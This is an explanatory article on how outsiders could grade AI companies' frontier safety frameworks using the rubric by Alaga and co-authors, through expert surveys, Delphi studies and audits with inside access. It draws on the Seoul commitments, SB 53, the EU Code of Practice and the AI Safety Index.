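# Who should grade AI companies' safety frameworks, and how: the surveys, Delphi studies and audits proposed by Jide Alaga and co-authors

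## What is graded, and why the rubric followed the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will keep severe risks from its frontier AI at an acceptable level. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones, and the risks include AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a system. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Companies write their own frameworks, and they have mostly also decided for themselves whether those frameworks are good enough.

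In September 2024, three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, proposed a way for outsiders to make that judgment. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out seven criteria, a scale from A to F and three methods for applying them. The methods are expert surveys, Delphi studies (surveys that participants repeat after seeing and discussing one another's anonymized reasons) and audits, in which assessors get non-public information and access to staff. The one completed grade sheet in the paper covers five hypothetical frameworks, and the researchers did not grade any real company.

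### Inside a safety framework

Alaga and colleagues break a typical framework into four parts. Under risk identification, a company describes how its models could lead to catastrophe and sets a threshold past which the risk becomes unacceptable. Risk assessment covers the tests, usually called model evaluations, that the company will run to look for dangerous capabilities, and the results that would count as finding one. Risk mitigation matches safeguards to levels of capability, and usually includes red lines at which the company must stop scaling or deploying a model until it can make the model safe. Risk governance specifies who monitors the company's compliance with the framework, who oversees the work, and who outside the company hears about evaluation results.

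For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, since replaced, required stricter safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks, gives this example. METR is the research nonprofit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

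The documents vary more than the four-part scheme suggests. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025. All had deployment safeguards and some accountability provisions, but only nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophic risks. Alaga and colleagues point out that each developer also decides for itself what "acceptable" means, so a grader has no agreed number to check a framework against. Their own threshold for a catastrophic harm, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, is 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs.

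### What the companies promised in Seoul

Many of these frameworks exist because companies promised them at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The governments' text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists eight commitments under three outcomes. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

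The first outcome, that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks, has five commitments. Companies will assess risks across a model's life cycle (I), set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable (II), explain how they will choose and apply mitigations (III), and state what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it (IV). They will also keep investing in their ability to do these things (V). The second outcome is accountability, and its only commitment is to adhere to the first five, with assigned roles and sufficient resources (VI). The third outcome is transparency. Companies will publish information about how they implement the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree (VII).

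Commitment VIII bears most directly on grading. It asks companies to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing three things: the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework, and the company's adherence to it. A company could keep this commitment by stating that it involves nobody. The text therefore lists what outsiders might usefully judge but leaves open who, if anyone, will judge it. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, nonetheless said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), published the same day, that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The commitments contain no procedure for doing so, and four months later three of his colleagues proposed one.

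### Categories, criteria and grades

The rubric has three categories, which Alaga and colleagues describe as corresponding roughly to the three Seoul outcomes. Effectiveness, or whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it, corresponds to the first outcome. Adherence corresponds closely to the second, since the rubric's indicators include roles and resources, the substance of commitment VI. Assurance, or whether third parties can vouch for the other two, corresponds to the third outcome but requires more. To do well on external scrutiny, a framework must include explicit commitments to periodic review by third parties, so a company that met commitment VIII by declaring that it involves no outsiders would presumably get an F.

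| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | How likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company adheres to it | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty and for measures that fail | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
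| Adherence | Feasibility | How difficult the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to comply | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the people who implement the framework have the means and the independence to do so | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
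| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties scrutinize the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

The 21 indicators are prompts for the grader. He or she works through the questions under a criterion and then gives one grade for the criterion as a whole. Grading every indicator separately is possible, but the authors think it will often take too long. They also advise against a single overall grade, or one grade per category, because either would lose important nuances. (A grader who wants to copy the indicators into a questionnaire should take them from the body of the paper. Its overview table describes clarity and comprehensiveness in identical words.)

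To grade credibility, the grader first looks for a logical account of how the framework's threat models, thresholds, evaluations and safeguards would together lead to acceptable risk. The grader then checks whether controlled experiments or relevant case studies support that account, and whether experts find it credible. Alaga and colleagues give expert agreement less weight than empirical evidence, partly because experts may be biased. They also separate credibility from current best practice, so a company could follow every recommended practice and still get a poor grade. They suggest that the ideal framework might lean toward training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

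Some of the criteria conflict. A very demanding framework may look credible but do badly on feasibility if the science behind its commitments does not exist or the company lacks the staff to carry them out. For robustness, the authors tell graders to consider whether the burden of an extra safety margin outweighs the reduction in risk.

Each grade is based on how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it has, and whether the effort put into it matches the stakes.

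| Grade | Satisfies the criterion | Room for improvement | Effort relative to the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold standard) | Fully | Marginal | Clearly commensurate |
| B | Mostly | Minor | Appears commensurate |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable | Just short of commensurate |
| D | Partially | Major | Not commensurate |
| E | Minimally | Weaknesses that put the overall quality in question | Clearly not commensurate |
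| F (substandard) | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from commensurate |

Even a C means that a company's effort falls short of what the risks require, though readers used to school marks may take it for a pass.

### The case for outside grading

The most straightforward reason to grade frameworks is to find their faults. Alaga and colleagues expect early frameworks to have significant shortcomings, because it is extremely difficult to ensure with high confidence that the risks of future models stay acceptable. They compare grading to peer review in science.

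Alaga and co-authors also hope that grading will start a race to the top. Many AI companies want to be seen as responsible, so they might improve to avoid a bad grade or to be best in class. Alaga and co-authors think this is most likely if the grades are public and seen as legitimate. The evidence since then is mixed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks for the organization SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, but they also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions without clear justification.

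A third argument is that regulators would have to assess safety frameworks if the law came to require them, and that skill takes time to build. Alaga and co-authors expected this need to arise under either rules-based or goals-based regulation. Under a rules-based approach, the law might require a company to implement a specific framework, and the regulator would check that it had. Under a goals-based approach, the law would require acceptable risk and let the company choose how to achieve it, so the regulator would have to judge whether the company's framework did.

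Grading also helps the public, since most people cannot evaluate a technical risk policy on their own. Companies may engage in "safety washing", presenting their frameworks as better than they are, which is hard to detect without an outside check. Working out how to evaluate frameworks can also help the industry develop best practices, according to the paper's summary.

Alaga and co-authors argue that companies should not "grade their own homework". They think governments should ultimately be responsible for deciding whether a framework is adequate, with input from academia and civil society. On that view, a survey completed by a panel of academics is only one input to the decision.

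The careers of two co-authors, Jide Alaga and Markus Anderljung, suggest that graders may not be fully detached. Alaga worked with Jonas Schuett on a scheme for companies to pause together when models turn out to have dangerous capabilities, then took a policy job at METR. He is now a research scientist on the AI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's page *Jide Alaga*, which lists him as an affiliate. Google DeepMind is one of the companies whose frameworks the rubric is meant to grade. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which now shapes what frameworks contain. These ties don't count against the rubric, but people who know frameworks well enough to grade them may often have similar ones.

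### From promise to legal duty

When the paper appeared, only four companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Magic. Magic had not signed the Seoul commitments, so 13 of the 16 signatories had not yet published the framework they had promised. MLex (2025) reported that on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the British government added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories, bringing the total to 20.

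Not all signatories kept the commitments. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks the Seoul promises, found that most of the original 16 had failed to meet every component, and it named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. In December 2025 METR listed twelve published frameworks, the first four plus those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and, by then, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues count the same twelve, and both sources name the same six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, puts the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. IBM has summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed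 and have published no such framework.

For the largest developers, publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave its effective date as 1 January 2026. Developers must have a framework if they have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if they and their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every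 year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding but does much less to ensure their quality. It suits a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own framework. An adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation would keep risks acceptable, needs a standard that the law does not supply. A document with little detail could touch on all ten topics and still earn mostly Ds and Es under the rubric. This is partly by design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their risk management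 and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover safety frameworks (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

California may go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with mandatory independent verification. That is close to what Alaga and colleagues wanted. These are still proposals, and Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no state rule sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

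The European Union took a different route. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice or by other means. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and must supply it to the EU's AI Office. Some requirements are fairly specific; for example, a company must define measurable tiers for each risk it identifies, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. "State-of-the-art" is a standard of quality, so an official deciding whether a company meets it has to judge the framework's content. Of the bodies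 that now receive these documents, the AI Office is probably closest to the government grader the three authors had in mind.

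## Running an expert survey or a Delphi study

An expert survey needs a published framework, a questionnaire and a group of willing experts. The company doesn't have to consent, so a university department or a nonprofit can run one. A Delphi study starts with the same questionnaire and adds a round of discussion.

### The questionnaire and the panel

The survey that Alaga and colleagues propose has one question for each of the seven criteria, with a short description of the criterion and its indicators below the question. Participants give a grade from A to F for each criterion. They can also give reasons, state their main uncertainties and suggest improvements. These comments are optional, but an organizer should probably require at least a sentence of reasons, since a company can't tell from a D alone what to fix.

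Grading by criterion is a compromise between workload and detail. Each expert would give 84 grades to cover the twelve frameworks that METR counted, compared with 252 if they graded all 21 indicators. Giving each framework one overall grade would take only twelve grades, but an expert who found a framework clearly written and scientifically weak would have to combine both opinions in one letter grade.

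Alaga and co-authors want a panel of independent specialists in AI safety and governance from governments, academia or civil society, preferably more than 20 of them. They concede that this will often be hard, because few people have the expertise and the questionnaire takes time. They also leave open who counts as an expert. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study of 272 people. They admitted anyone with two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions, and they let participants rate only the risks they knew about. As a result, between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. At the same rates, a panel of 22 would shrink to between 3 and 13 graders per question. The seven grading criteria are less specialized than the study's 24 risks, so the loss would probably be smaller, but an organizer who wants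 20 informed grades on every criterion should recruit well over 20 people.

### Averaging 22 grades

Suppose that 22 experts grade one framework on credibility, and two give it a B, eight a C, seven a D, four an E and one an F. (These numbers are invented.) To average the grades, the organizer converts them to points, from 5 for an A down to 0 for an F. The mean is 50/22, or 2.27, a little above a D. The median, which is the middle grade when all 22 are in order, is also a D, but the most common grade is a C. Publishing the full count is useful because a headline could accurately report either the D or the C.

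Alaga and colleagues suggest reporting the variance as well as the average. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1.03 here. Dividing it by the square root of the number of graders gives the standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary from one panel to another:

1.03 / √22 ≈ 0.22

With seven graders and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.39. A 95% interval for the mean runs from about 1.8 to 2.7 with 22 graders, and from about 1.3 to 3.2 with seven. So 22 graders are too few to tell whether the average expert would choose a D or a C, and with only seven, an E can't be ruled out either.

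Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the organizer had drawn the experts at random from a large pool. In practice organizers invite people they have heard of, and some decline. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried about it than their peers. If so, a panel of 200 volunteers would have the same slant as a panel of 20, but a smaller standard error.

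Averaging also treats the letters as equally spaced. A grader who moves from E to F changes the mean as much as one who moves from B to C, though the rubric doesn't define those steps as equal. The median avoids this assumption because it uses only the order of the grades, but it is less sensitive. In the example, the two Bs could become As without changing the median.

### The AI Safety Index

The closest thing to such a survey in regular use is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One of the experts, Robert Trager, also holds a post at GovAI, where the rubric originated, which suggests that the pool of graders is not large.

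The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, gave the same sheets to every reviewer and later published them. This is worth copying, since companies revise their frameworks often and two graders without a common file may disagree simply because they have read different versions.

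Reviewers gave each company one grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. One of the six domains, safety frameworks, has four indicators, which the institute adapted from SaferAI's scheme: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

| Company | Safety-framework grade | Points from the reviewers' comments |
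|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | The most detailed framework, but the company retreated from its commitment to pause unilaterally |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Sound mapping of security levels, but unclear who has authority to decide |
| Meta | C- | Strong threat modeling, but weak on chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | D | Some useful thresholds, but no defined decision-making authority |
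| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No published framework; some credit for a dedicated safety team |
| Z.ai | D- | No published framework; some credit for a dedicated safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | No published framework |

These letter grades aren't equivalent to the rubric's. The index uses the American grade-point scale, which has pluses and minuses but no E, and on which a C is worth 2 points instead of the 3 in the example above. The index also grades companies that have no safety framework, while under the rubric there would be nothing to grade for these companies.

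Rounding can also change a grade. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. The score is rounded down to a C in the index's summary table but appears as a C+ in the text of the results section. Anyone who converts average scores back into letter grades should publish the rounding rule.

The Future of Life Institute's index is a survey rather than a Delphi study, because the grading procedure it describes has no step in which reviewers confer or revise their grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes the averages without any measure of spread. Anthropic's B- could mean that everyone chose something close to a B-, or that the panel split between As and Cs. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so each grade is an average of at most seven reviewers' grades. The comments show some disagreement. On governance, for example, some reviewers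 found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Confidentiality may well make reviewers franker, but the institute could publish the number of As, Bs and Cs without names, though in a panel this small some readers might guess who gave which grade.

The institute acknowledges other limits. It relies mainly on public information, which the companies control, and it can't verify their claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Poor disclosure and poor practice can look the same from outside, and some important matters, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, are mostly hidden. The institute also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them weight the indicators makes the results somewhat less consistent. A rubric survey would share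 most of these problems. Inside access, the subject of the next section, would help with the missing information but not with differences in reviewers' judgment.

The written comments are arguably more useful than the letter grades because they show a company what to change. OpenAI's C+, for example, is accompanied by a recommendation to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

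### Adding a workshop

Alaga and colleagues consider a survey the cheaper option. It gives a clear grade for each criterion and draws on expert judgment that is hard to put into words. But a fixed questionnaire can miss details that matter for a particular framework, and graders have no chance to argue with each other.

In a Delphi study, participants first complete the survey and give reasons for their grades. The organizer then sends everyone the combined results, with anonymized summaries of the reasons. Participants discuss these in a workshop, and afterward they can change their grades. The organizer may repeat the cycle until the panel reaches consensus, but Alaga and co-authors don't think this is strictly necessary. The final report sets out where the experts agreed and disagreed, their main insights, and an assessment of the framework as a whole.

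A panel large enough for the survey is too large for a single discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour workshop on whether language models help criminals write malware. The organizers split the experts into two groups because, they explain, groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. By that rule, 22 graders would need five groups. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read each question and make an estimate, then five minutes to discuss it. At that pace, grading one framework on seven criteria would take about an hour and a half.

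Here is the earlier example again, with invented results for a second round. All 22 experts stay to the end.

| Grade | First round | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 11 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Median | D | D |
| Standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.87 |

The mean has barely changed, but the spread has fallen by about a sixth, and D is now clearly the most common grade. The experts agree more after the discussion, but that doesn't show that their grades are more accurate.

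The table can't support that. Suppose that three graders moved from C to D, and the only one who had given an F also moved to D. Perhaps the three learned in the workshop that the company's evidence for its biological safeguards came from one small trial, and the fourth learned of a commitment they had overlooked. Or perhaps a famous professor said early on that the framework was obviously a D, and all four went along to avoid an argument. The totals would be the same in both cases. They could also hide far more movement, since a grader who goes from C to D cancels out one who goes from D to C.

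The written stage gives some protection against deference, because participants don't know whose reasons they are reading. A live workshop removes much of that protection. Two papers on modeling AI risk use a version of Delphi called the IDEA protocol, in which experts make separate estimates before and after a discussion. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, run the workshop, and the experts then make their final estimates on their own. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says that experts need not reach consensus or even change their first estimates. A grading panel could easily adopt the same rule.

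The organizer should also keep each person's grades from both rounds under a code number and ask for a sentence explaining every change. A third set of grades, collected after the written feedback but before the workshop, would separate the effect of the written reasons from the effect of the people in the room. Notes on who spoke first would help too. If the panel has split into five groups, the organizer can check whether groups with a prominent member moved toward that member's original grade. With so few people, the result would be suggestive rather than conclusive, but more informative than the averages.

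A Delphi study from outside AI shows why it is useful to record how each panelist's ratings change between rounds. In *Strategies to enhance risk communication about medicines in Malaysia*, the standard deviation of the ratings fell for 21 of the 23 strategies that the panel rated twice. The researchers also tracked each person's ratings, and the median change was zero for 31 of the 39 panelists. Most people had kept most of their ratings, and a modest number of changes had narrowed the spread. The individual records don't show why anyone changed a rating, but without them a reader could think that the whole panel had changed its mind.

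### How strong is the evidence on Delphi's drawbacks?

The warning that participants may drift toward "leading" experts comes from a 2010 *Nature* article by the volcanologist Willy Aspinall, reproduced in Curry (2015). Aspinall writes that this often happens but gives no figures, so the claim rests on his experience as a practitioner. He has firmer evidence about experts' confidence. In 2003 he asked a group of experts how quickly old British earth dams fail once they start leaking inside. He also tested them with eleven questions whose answers were already known, and the more cautious experts did better than those who were very sure of themselves. Aspinall adds that scientific prestige doesn't predict performance either. If he's right, a panel doesn't become more accurate by deferring to its most eminent member.

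Aspinall prefers an alternative developed by Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who do well on such test questions. It's hard to see how this would work for most of the rubric, because nobody knows the correct credibility grade for a framework. An organizer could perhaps test graders on predictions that can be checked later, such as whether a company will meet its own deadline for a risk report. The results would be some evidence of how well graders judge compliance, but much weaker evidence of how well they judge credibility.

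Specialists also disagree about what a Delphi study is for. *The Delphi Technique* (Hsu and Sandford, 2007), which Alaga and colleagues cite, describes it as a process that aims at convergence of opinion, and cautions that organizers may unintentionally steer participants through the feedback. Cooke, whom Aspinall quotes, objects that imposing agreement will "promote confusion between consensus and certainty". For grading, Cooke's objection seems stronger than the case for convergence. If experts disagree about whether a framework would keep risks acceptable, the public ought to know, and an organizer who keeps adding rounds until the disagreement disappears may just be wearing people down. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would avoid this.

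The practical objection is that Delphi studies take a long time and lose participants. Hsu and Sandford's *Minimizing Non-Response in The Delphi Process* (2007) points out that organizers need a good response in the first round and must maintain it in every later one. The study by Saeri and colleagues suggests that, at least for AI experts, recruitment is the harder part. Of 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) took part. Of the 272 participants from all sources, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. At those rates, an organizer who wants 22 people to finish needs about 28 to start, which takes about 140 invitations. A one-round survey would avoid only the dropout from 28 to 22.

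That retention rate may overstate how well the method keeps participants. Many of them are among the paper's 188 authors, and a grading exercise might not be able to offer an incentive as strong as authorship. Instead of holding workshops, the researchers sent participants histograms of the ratings, along with anonymous comments and summaries. They also filled in everyone's earlier answers to save time, which made the survey easy to finish but also made it easy to leave answers unchanged. Participants still argued in writing, and one complained that other experts had underestimated how far users themselves provoke toxic output from chatbots. An all-written Delphi study could therefore keep some of the benefit of discussion while avoiding both the scheduling problem and the influence of a famous professor.

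A grading panel could borrow the same study's test for consensus. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly, though their supplement puts the second figure at 50%. In the invented second round above, 20 of the 22 grades (91%) are within one grade of the median, D, but only 11 (exactly 50%) are Ds. The panel therefore fails both versions of the test, even though its grades have moved closer together.

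Saeri and colleagues found agreement mostly at the ends of their scales. Experts reached consensus on 81% of items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of items with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of that gap follows from how medians work, since a median at the very top of a scale means that at least half of the answers are there, whereas a median in the middle can come from a split panel. The result is still a bad sign for grading, because if most real frameworks deserve a C or a D, a Delphi panel will often be working in the part of the scale where experts find it hardest to agree.

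Organizers have some ways to reduce the work involved. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as panelists in risk estimation, checking them against published cybersecurity benchmarks and earlier human estimates. Safety frameworks have no equivalent benchmark, and using a model from one of the graded companies would be awkward, so for now language models seem better suited to drafting summaries than to grading. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a simpler method. A single ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, and the researchers reduced the load by skipping steps in the attack that were already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI. A grading panel could similarly survey all seven criteria, then hold workshops only on the ones where the first grades are far apart.

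## Commissioning an audit with inside access

Unlike survey participants, auditors can have access to internal documents, staff and, if the company allows it, safety tests in progress. The company must consent to this access, so it will usually commission the audit itself.

### What the auditors do

Alaga and colleagues divide an audit into two components, choosing the auditors and conducting the audit. A company might commission an academic institution, a civil society organization or an audit firm, or it might assemble a panel of individual experts, much as companies recruit outsiders for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The auditors use the rubric as their standard and grade the same seven criteria as survey participants, but they can also draw on non-public information. They may interview key staff, review financial documents, and visit the company's offices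 to run safety tests or watch staff run them. In return, they will probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

Alaga and co-authors think this access helps most with credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. The only reason they give is that auditors have more time and information, but the indicators suggest more specific reasons. To judge whether a published promise to protect model weights from foreign intelligence services is feasible, a grader needs to see the company's budget and staffing plan. For compliance, an auditor can find out whether staff bonuses reward following the framework or shipping on time. Empowerment depends partly on whether the product team can overrule the safety team, which an auditor can probably learn best from private interviews. For credibility, the auditor can ask for unpublished experiments, including any that went badly.

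Robustness arguably belongs on the list too, since companies do most of their stress testing in private. Transparency probably doesn't, because an auditor who has spent a month inside the company may find it hard to judge how the framework reads to someone who knows only the published text. A commissioner could reasonably leave that grade to a survey. External scrutiny is also awkward for auditors to grade. One of its two indicators is whether third parties audit the framework's implementation, so the auditors would partly be assessing their own engagement.

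Alaga and co-authors acknowledge that audits take significantly more time than surveys or Delphi studies and may cost more. An audit also succeeds only if the company cooperates fully and doesn't interfere. A company could seriously undermine the audit without refusing any request, for example by delivering documents late or sending a lawyer to every interview.

Under the transparency criterion, companies should ideally publish audit results, but the authors don't make publication a condition of the audit. A commissioner should settle before the work begins who will receive the grades, because a company that has privately received a D has little reason to publish it.

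### Can a company choose its own grader?

The paper is inconsistent about who may conduct an audit. In the summary, Alaga and colleagues describe audits by a third party, but in the main text they allow "internal or external audits". In the conclusion, they argue that companies shouldn't grade themselves, although an internal audit would more or less let them do that.

The word "internal" may be a drafting oversight, because all the auditors they then suggest are outsiders. Removing it would solve only part of the problem, since the company would still choose the auditor and presumably pay for the audit.

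The passages fit together better if grading a framework is separate from deciding whether it is adequate. The authors want governments to make that decision. An audit that a company commissions could then be evidence for it, and an internal audit would be weaker evidence, useful mainly for finding faults early. But this works only if the government sees the auditors' report, which the paper's procedure doesn't guarantee.

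### Reviewing compliance

Jonas Schuett, one of the rubric's three authors, also co-wrote the most detailed guide to part of this task, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The guide covers only whether a company follows its own framework, and leaves reviews of whether the framework is adequate to separate work. When it was written, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

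In the rubric, credibility and robustness concern adequacy, while the compliance criterion covers how likely a company is to keep its commitments. A compliance reviewer asks whether the company has kept them so far. That question is easier to answer and doesn't require judging how much a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. But a company could pass its review every year while following a framework that deserves an E for credibility.

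Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including the "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) and evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which specialize in testing AI models.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
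| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgments rather than measurements, but the main pattern is plausible. Accounting firms know how to conduct a review but know little about frontier AI, and the reverse is true of evaluation firms. The authors therefore suggest that a Big Four firm could lead the review and hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor. Law firms offer the client an unusual advantage because attorney-client privilege can protect sensitive findings, but this is a disadvantage for a public that wants to know them.

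The paper also sets out three designs, and a company can mix elements of them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | High-level sources, such as organization charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
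| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to noncompliance | No delays | Delay some actions until compliant in a few key areas | Delay some actions until compliant in more key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

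Homewood and colleagues think the first two designs are feasible for leading companies, but outsiders would learn very little from the minimalist one. The authors note that high-level documents may not reveal gaps between policy and practice, and that a bare announcement gives outsiders only minimal assurance.

### Leaks, conflicts, vague promises and silence

Reviewers who can read a company's security plans can also leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions used in other sensitive industries: logging every file a reviewer opens, restricting each reviewer to certain material, keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, and vetting reviewers like new employees. A company can also share less, but reviewers will then be less confident in their findings.

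Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. Reviewers want to keep large clients, and a small firm that gets most of its income from one AI company has more to lose by displeasing it. The authors advise companies to pick a reviewer that doesn't sell them anything else, such as consulting or model evaluations. But they also suggest bringing in an evaluation firm, and they count such firms' existing relationships with AI companies as an advantage. A firm that a company already pays to test its models has the conflict they warn about. The company could instead hire an evaluation firm that has never worked for it, though there may not be many of those.

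Vague commitments leave the reviewer with nothing definite to check. Anthropic's framework, for example, said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, which it could satisfy by doing nothing. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that would trigger the consultation. They also suggest translating each commitment into controls, specific measures a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Controls for keeping a safety case (the argument that a model is safe) accurate after release might include two named monitors, a threat-model review every quarter and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. This method makes the results more consistent, but a company could have all its controls in place and still have a bad safety case.

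Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain financially if a model ships on time. There is also a legal reason for silence, since a review showing that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence in court. Alaga and co-authors recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. Employees on a safety team of eight may doubt that a survey is really anonymous, so the whistleblower protections probably matter more than the surveys.

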